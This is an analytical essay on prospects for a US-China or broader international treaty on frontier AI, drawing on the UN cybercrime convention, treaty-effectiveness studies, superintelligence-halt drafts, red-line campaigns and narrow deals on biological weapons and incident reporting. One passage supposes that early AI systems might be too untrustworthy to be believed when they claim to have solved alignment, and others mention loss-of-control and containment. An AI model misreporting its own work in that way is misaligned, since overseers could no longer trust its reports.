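The UN Convention against Cybercrime is the UN's most recent treaty on digital technology, so it shows what UN negotiations in this area can achieve now. It obliges states to outlaw offences such as hacking and online fraud and to share electronic evidence, but it does not limit a technology.

Russia started the process that led to the UN cybercrime convention with a 2019 resolution, according to Just Security. Russia wanted the convention to cover offences such as "extremism" and "discrediting the authorities", but negotiators mostly limited the text to hacking and fraud, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 24 December 2024. The State Department, under President Biden, had welcomed the agreed text, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

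By 4 December 2026 the UN Cybercrime Convention had 96 signatories, including Britain, Canada, Australia and two thirds of the EU's members (Propp 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). Only three states had ratified it, and it needs 40. The United Nations' *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité* lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. All three ratified with a reservation that keeps disputes about the convention out of the International Court of Justice. China signed on the first day, 25 October 2025, but had not ratified it.

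The United States has not signed the convention. The State Department said in October 2025 that it "continues to review the treaty", The Record reported, and that was still its position in September 2026, according to FIRE's *Countries are hiding censorship in ‘cybercrime’ bills*. FIRE, an American free-speech group, objects that governments could use the convention to get help pursuing critics, because it covers any crime that carries at least four years in prison. The convention closes for signature on 31 December 2026, but states can still join later.

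The United States has little to gain by signing the UN cybercrime convention. It already belongs to the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention, which Russia and China never joined, and American companies hold much of the data that other governments would request. It did not sign, even though Western states won most of the argument over the text. The United States could also decline to sign an AI convention drafted at the UN, particularly if the president who took part in the negotiations had left office.

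The text may also change after states have signed it. A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider a protocol, which Propp expects Russia to use to argue again for controlling information. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that governments have not agreed on how outsiders may take part in the convention's meetings.

### What treaties achieve

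A treaty is worth the effort of getting it signed only if it changes something. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's impact. It combined the 82 better studies, which gave 199 estimates for 53 treaties.

In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman found that treaties on trade and finance mostly worked, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. Enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion, was the only design choice that seemed to help in those fields. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. They also found that treaties negotiated through economic organisations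 had measurable effects while those negotiated through UN agencies did not, and that larger forums tended to produce weaker treaties.

Studies found larger treaty effects when they measured from signature than from ratification or entry into force, even though signature alone usually does not bind a state to a treaty's terms. One suggested explanation is that negotiating and signing change behaviour through social pressure. If so, the cybercrime convention may already have had much of its influence, and an American signature on an AI convention might matter even without Senate consent.

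No published rebuttal seems to have appeared, but the result has limits. Governments choose which treaties to join and when, so the studies cannot fully separate a treaty's effect from the reasons for joining it. The reviewers also converted results to z-statistics, which divide an estimate by its standard error. This puts child labour and trade volumes on one scale, but a large study of a small effect can score as highly as a small study of a large one. Treaties that nearly every state has joined, such as the NPT, are hard to study because there are few outsiders for comparison. The result also doesn't show that negotiations fail because they take place at the UN, since the UN tends to get the problems that nobody has a commercial reason to solve.

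Enforcement is still a problem for an AI convention because a limit on frontier training would have to be enforced against the leading states themselves. These states have readily accepted enforcement aimed at others, such as inspections of non-nuclear states or trade bans on countries outside a treaty.

### How AI compares

Five conditions recur in the successful cases, though no treaty met all of them equally well.

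| Condition | NPT | Montreal Protocol | Biological weapons | Test ban | Ceiling on frontier AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger the leaders shared | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Disputed |
| Rules that favoured the leaders | Strongly | Yes | Somewhat | Yes | No |
| Cheap verification | Fairly | Yes | No | Mostly | Only for large sites |
| Available substitutes | Not needed, as leaders kept their arsenals | Soon | Nuclear weapons | Computer simulation | None |
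| Few key parties | Yes | Yes | No | No, 44 | Yes, for now |

AI compares best with technologies covered by earlier treaties on the number of parties involved, and in one respect it may be easier to police than nuclear technology. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control, but only one to three companies at many steps in the AI chip supply chain. This would make trade measures like those in the Montreal Protocol practical against most countries that don't join.

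A ceiling on training does worst on the availability of substitutes and on who benefits. A government that wants the best model has no substitute for a frontier model, and an equal limit would take away the American lead.

A narrower treaty, such as one requiring developers to keep their models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, would fit the precedents better. The United States and China both fear that terrorists will get such weapons, and a model with that safeguard can still write software or run a factory, much as a refrigerator still works without CFCs. The leading states would keep their models, as the nuclear powers kept their bombs. But China would have to restrict the release of open models, which currently earn it goodwill in the countries that would object most strongly to a two-tier system.

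### Cases chosen after the fact

These comparisons are vulnerable to hindsight. Once we know that the Montreal Protocol succeeded, it is easy to find reasons why it had to. When it was signed in 1987, substitutes for CFCs had been promised but not yet delivered, and China and India had not joined. The ten cases were also chosen because they are famous, and they are too few to show which of the five conditions matter, since five conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways.

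The nuclear test ban is the best evidence against a simple checklist. The United States had carried out over 1,000 nuclear tests, about half of all those ever held, and had the best computers for simulating more, so a ban would have preserved its advantage. The Senate still rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. Opponents doubted that monitors would detect small tests and that old warheads would stay reliable. Predictions have not done well either. After the signing ceremony in Hanoi, the Global Initiative, which studies organised crime, expected the cybercrime convention to reach 40 ratifications quickly.

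These cases show that leading powers sometimes accept limits, and that two hostile ones can draft a treaty together, but we can't estimate from them how likely this is to happen again.

### Private companies and a general technology

Companies lead AI, but treaties have limited company-led technologies before. Companies made nearly all CFCs, and governments applied the limits to them through national law. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went further by sending international inspectors into private chemical plants. American manufacturers lobbied for it, partly because it restricts trade in some chemicals with states that don't join, and the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26. AI differs more in how much the companies stand to lose. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling frontier models.

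A harder objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology, which would also make a liability convention difficult to draft. Negotiators could ban CFCs by chemical formula, but the same AI model can have both harmless and dangerous uses. Nuclear technology is the closest parallel, since uranium can fuel a reactor or a bomb. Under the NPT, inspectors track the material, much as they would track chips under the verification proposals for AI.

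In 1968 a State Department analyst warned that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then withdraw and quickly build a weapon. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, though Finke notes that the UN still does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. A state bound by a limit on AI training could likewise build permitted data centres, hire researchers and collect data, then leave the treaty and train the forbidden model within months.

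## What kinds of agreement are proposed, and which could both powers sign?

The strictest proposal is a worldwide halt to developing superintelligence, which its supporters want the United States and China to enforce together. Like any strict limit on AI training, it has to address the risk that a state will leave the treaty and build the forbidden model within months. Other proposals include an international institution that willing states could found without the two powers, a short list of prohibited uses of AI, and narrow deals on dangers that both powers already fear. Only the narrow deals are close to what Washington and Beijing have accepted so far.

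### A halt led by the United States and China

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would stop the development of superintelligence, in the older sense of the word, possibly for decades. They argue that governments tolerate much less danger in other fields, such as nuclear power, where states impose strict rules against risks hundreds of times less likely than the 10% chance of extinction that many experts see in advanced AI.

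Some proposals would stop training early because nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control everyone who runs it, which is much harder than controlling the few companies that can train one.

Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that no country gains from building AI that could wipe out humanity. If so, agreeing to a halt is not a concession to a rival. Scher and colleagues add that a government could support a halt for other reasons, such as fear of mass unemployment or war. Under a halt, people could keep using today's models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

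An Executive Council would run the treaty, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. The United States and China would be the council's only initial members, though it could admit other states later. Scher and colleagues want few members so that the council can change the rules quickly, for instance by lowering the ceiling on training compute after an advance in algorithms. But India or Brazil would be joining a treaty whose limits two other states could change.

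The ban on research would be the hardest part to check, since it concerns what people think and write. Scher and colleagues expect checking it to be manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, because a new algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research.

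Members would first impose export controls on chips against states outside the treaty, then sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt a superintelligence project, presumably including sabotage or force. A country with no say in the council might find that last step alarming.

Critics worry that monitoring chips and researchers would strengthen authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence, which would be worse. This argument persuades only people who think that superintelligence is near and that its owners could control it.

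Some AI companies hope that AI can soon do the research needed to make more advanced systems safe, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues consider this a gamble, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to be believed when they claim to have solved it. Governments that agree with the companies have little reason to accept a halt lasting decades.

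The main obstacle is still a lack of political will, as Trump's remarks in Shenzhen in November 2026 showed. The drafters therefore propose to reach the treaty in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency measures. The American-Chinese dialogue and planned incident channel could be that first stage, although neither government has described them as a step towards a halt.

### How a halt would end

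A government will want to know how long it must give up the benefits of more advanced AI. Finke looked at treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer, and found that none named conditions under which the whole treaty would end. Their exit provisions mostly dealt with a single state that wanted to leave.

Finke judges possible endings by whether they track the real danger, whether everyone can tell when the condition has been met, how much sovereignty they leave to each state, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully. Each option does badly on at least one test:

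- If the treaty had no ending, states would give up the most sovereignty. Under the Vienna Convention, a state usually cannot leave a treaty that makes no provision for it.
- A fixed period is easy to check and has good precedents, but companies that expected the limit to lapse could spend the time preparing for a burst of development. They would also lobby governments not to renew it.
- An expert council could decide when AI was safe enough, but governments might disagree with its view of the risk and resent having to follow it. The council could instead judge progress on a published list of research problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics.

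Finke recommends combining them. The limit would run for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising it. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. About seven in ten of the notice periods in 86 international agreements that other researchers analysed are longer than that.

Scher and colleagues would keep the halt until researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They would also want strong controls on misuse. A leading state would probably prefer Finke's version because it sets a date.

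But an expiry date gives the leader limited protection. China is about seven months behind, and a ceiling on training would let it catch up well before a limit of, say, three years expired. The United States would then restart the race without its lead and might never regain it. Finke avoids this difficulty by assuming that the signatories already fear AI as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. These exit conditions would help governments that had decided to negotiate, but they are unlikely to persuade any to start.

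### An institution backed by willing states

In September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, sent Canada's Mark Carney a message about controlling AI. Carney replied within ten minutes that Canada would take part, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, a Greek summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting. Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published their joint call on 21 September.

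The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 leaders at the launch, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which explains why press counts range from 20 to 22. Support extended well beyond the West, to countries including Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and Bahrain. The list remained open to other leaders.

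The leaders asked companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Their boldest request was that UN members "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed capability thresholds. The leaders did not define the thresholds or commit to founding such an institution.

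Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country joined the call because AI's risks cross borders and safeguards therefore need international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reported that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The call does not include a slowdown in AI development, so in principle a frontier state could join and keep its lead.

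Supporters also think willing governments could act fast. A former OECD chief of staff argues in IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* that states created the International Energy Agency soon after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and a task force against money laundering in 1989, without waiting for the perfect institution. But the United States helped to found both, as it did the atomic energy agency. The same article says an international deal on a 15% minimum corporate tax unravelled once Trump pulled the United States out. The tax deal is the closer parallel to an AI institution without the United States, and it suggests that such an institution would struggle.

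Many analysts told the *Wall Street Journal* much the same about any standards body without American and Chinese support. The countries pressing for safeguards mostly buy frontier AI rather than build it. An institution without a frontier state as a member could inspect only what companies chose to show it.

The leaders left open whether the institution should belong to the UN. Stubb does not seem to have explained this directly, but he set out his general view in a speech to the General Assembly the next day. He called for "plurilateralism", meaning ad hoc alliances of states where broad cooperation is out of reach, provided they support the UN system and do not replace it, according to Calea Europeană's *Stubb pledează la ONU pentru "plurilateralism" și un "nou moment San Francisco"*. Leaving the question open also has a practical advantage. The American government distrusts the UN and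 the Chinese government insists on it, so naming either kind of institution at the start would have given one of them an easy reason to refuse.

Scientists and companies have since moved in the same direction. On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards for AI models capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents. They wanted such models cut off from outside networks at first, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). On 9 November in Paris, Finland and other governments joined researchers and large AI companies in pledging to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings of serious incidents, according to Teige's *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (2026). A company's pledge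 can cover its models even if its government doesn't join, but the company can drop the pledge.

An American standards body would have been a natural partner for an international one, and the administration came fairly close to creating such a body. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one modelled on the industry regulator for American stockbrokers, to which companies would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Some Trump officials liked the idea, but Reporter.gr reports that it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk told the president they opposed it. In September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, instead signed a voluntary accord at the White House with no formal means of enforcement.

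### Agreed red lines

In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which uses and behaviours of AI to ban and how to enforce the bans. The French Center for AI Safety, the Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, organised the campaign. Its signatories included a former president of the UN General Assembly and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

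Red lines are attractive because governments that disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction can still agree that a machine should not launch nuclear missiles. They also don't have to set a limit on chips. According to the news site CoinGeek, the organisers pointed out that some AI companies already have red lines in their own safety policies. A treaty would stop a company from rewriting its policy when a competitor pulled ahead.

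The campaign gave examples of red lines but endorsed none of them, which made it easier to sign and left the hard choices to governments. Less than a month before the deadline, governments had no general agreement on red lines, and progress on the campaign's examples was uneven.

| Example of a red line | Nearest that governments had come by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No handing of nuclear launch authority or critical command decisions to AI | The United States and China agreed in 2024 on human control of the launch decision only |
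| No killing by weapons without meaningful human control | Parties to the weapons convention agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 |
| No social scoring or mass surveillance by AI | The EU bans social scoring in its own law; the Council of Europe convention leaves bans to each party |
| No uncontrolled release of agents that can attack critical infrastructure | The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for incidents, but no ban |

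Three of the four examples mainly restrict what governments do themselves. A state can easily condemn a terrorist's use of AI, but a ban on mass surveillance would apply to its own police and intelligence services, which would have to prove that they were complying. The line on cyber agents mostly concerns private conduct, but both powers have military hackers who would want an exception.

### Narrow deals

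On 23 September 2026 the heads of two leading American AI companies brought more modest proposals to the Security Council. Anthropic's Dario Amodei first proposed narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he also called for evaluation systems that states could use to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments. Third, he proposed common tests for misuse and loss of control, and notification of incidents that matter to global security.

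OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for similar standards, a quick way to report and classify incidents, and secure channels through which governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure could share newly found vulnerabilities. He argued that rival countries had come together before "in the face of a powerful new technology", The Korea Times reported.

The argument for starting with these proposals is that each addresses a danger both powers acknowledge and leaves their companies free to build AI. Companies also have a commercial interest in common rules because they would rather face one test than many. That interest is a reason to read their suggested wording closely, but it doesn't make the proposals bad.

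A ban on AI-made biological weapons would need careful drafting to add anything to the Biological Weapons Convention, which already forbids states to develop such weapons by any method and requires them to stop people on their territory from doing so. The useful addition would be to require states to make developers test their models for the ability to help create these weapons, and block it.

The American government has already taken a position close to this. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Trump promised the UN General Assembly in September 2025 to lead worldwide enforcement of the Biological Weapons Convention, using a new AI system to check compliance. NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, welcomed the pledge. The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed* criticises the remarks for lacking detail, but notes that Trump was reading from a script,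 so the pledge was probably agreed policy. An American official could therefore present a deal on biological weapons as the president's own idea.

Checking such a deal would take fewer inspectors than checking a training limit. Once a company releases a model, the other government can download it or buy access and try to get dangerous help from it. American and British testers did this with the Chinese model Kimi K3 when they measured its cyber skills. These tests would not reveal what unreleased models can do, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was one OpenAI used only internally.

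Open models are the main difficulty, since a strict duty might forbid publication of the most capable ones. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the same Council meeting that the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else, and asked for wider use of open tools. China has built much of its influence on open tools. Negotiators could limit the rule to models above a defined threshold of biological skill and let developers publish the rest.

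| Clause | Nearest American position | Nearest Chinese position | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep AI from helping to make biological weapons | Trump's 2025 pledge | Its AI regulator has flagged misuse in biology | A rule for open models |
| Report serious incidents | Agreed to a channel in September 2026 | The same | A shared definition, and a duty on companies to tell their government |
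| Use common tests for dangerous abilities | Bessent spoke of sharing testing methods | Its 2025 action plan proposes common methods | A decision on who runs the tests |
| Let other states verify commitments | Rejects oversight by international bodies | Has not publicly accepted inspection | Nearly everything |

Both powers could sign the first two clauses without reversing anything they have said, and probably the third if each kept control of its own testing. Bengio gave the Council a sensible starting point, a common definition of an AI incident. Without one, American and Chinese officials could both follow the agreement in good faith and still report different things.

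### Forecasts

Nobody seems to have published an expert survey that puts a probability on an American-Chinese treaty on AI, so the available forecasts are qualitative. The most recent is by Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), a Greek translation of an essay published in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December, he sees little hope that the two countries will agree to a binding treaty on the pace of AI, at least for now. He thinks a dedicated international body to set AI standards, modelled on the boards that govern global finance, is realistic in the short term.

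Under that model, the United States and China would extend to AI a kind of obligation they have already accepted in banking. Both belong to the Basel Committee, whose standards have no legal force until national regulators adopt them. Trager's critics would have to address this advantage.

Any numerical forecast would depend heavily on its wording. If Trump and Xi put the incident channel into a signed and binding executive agreement, it would count as a treaty in international law, and a forecast of "a US-China AI treaty" would be correct. Most people who want a treaty would feel they still did not have one. A more useful forecast would cover whether both states will be legally bound by a given date to limit or test frontier models, and whether anybody outside each country can check.

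### Which states should go first

Willing states could write a broad treaty now and hope that the powers join later. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, proposed by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, covers sharing access to safe AI and the income from it, as well as preventing misuse and loss of control. This wide scope gives poorer countries a reason to take part, but frontier states would have more to object to, since they would be asked to share their profits as well as accept safety rules.

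Alternatively, the United States and China could settle a short text between themselves and then open it to other states, much as the superpowers wrote the core of the Non-Proliferation Treaty first. The two governments could negotiate faster and would not have to accept terms that others had drafted. But they might agree on what suits them and ignore everyone else.

Some critics think a treaty without the frontier states would do harm. Scher and colleagues argue that if only cautious countries stop, the technology could be left to the least careful. Such a treaty might also give the false impression that governments had dealt with the problem. According to cash.ch, Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch prefers enforcing existing law to negotiating a world agreement, and thinks the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would quickly end companies' irresponsible behaviour.

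Defenders reply that a treaty can set a standard for states that never join. The United States stayed out of the landmine ban, but in 2014 President Barack Obama announced that it would follow the ban's main rules everywhere except the Korean peninsula. Trump cancelled that policy in 2020, so the ban's influence on US policy didn't last.

Which side is right depends on what the treaty requires. A training limit would prevent nothing if only states that train no frontier models joined it, and its members could mistake it for protection. A rule that companies must pass independent tests before selling a model in any member country would work without the United States signing, because American companies want those customers. Germany, Canada, Australia and the other supporters of the September call could adopt that rule together, and the two powers could use the tests they developed if they ever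 wanted common ones.

Members would have to avoid wording the rule in ways that made it harder for the powers to join. A treaty open only to democracies would exclude China, and one that put verification under the UN would probably keep the United States out. The two powers could also add a clause to their incident agreement letting any other state receive the warnings if it reported its own incidents. Australia would have an obvious reason to sign up after the Medicare breach.
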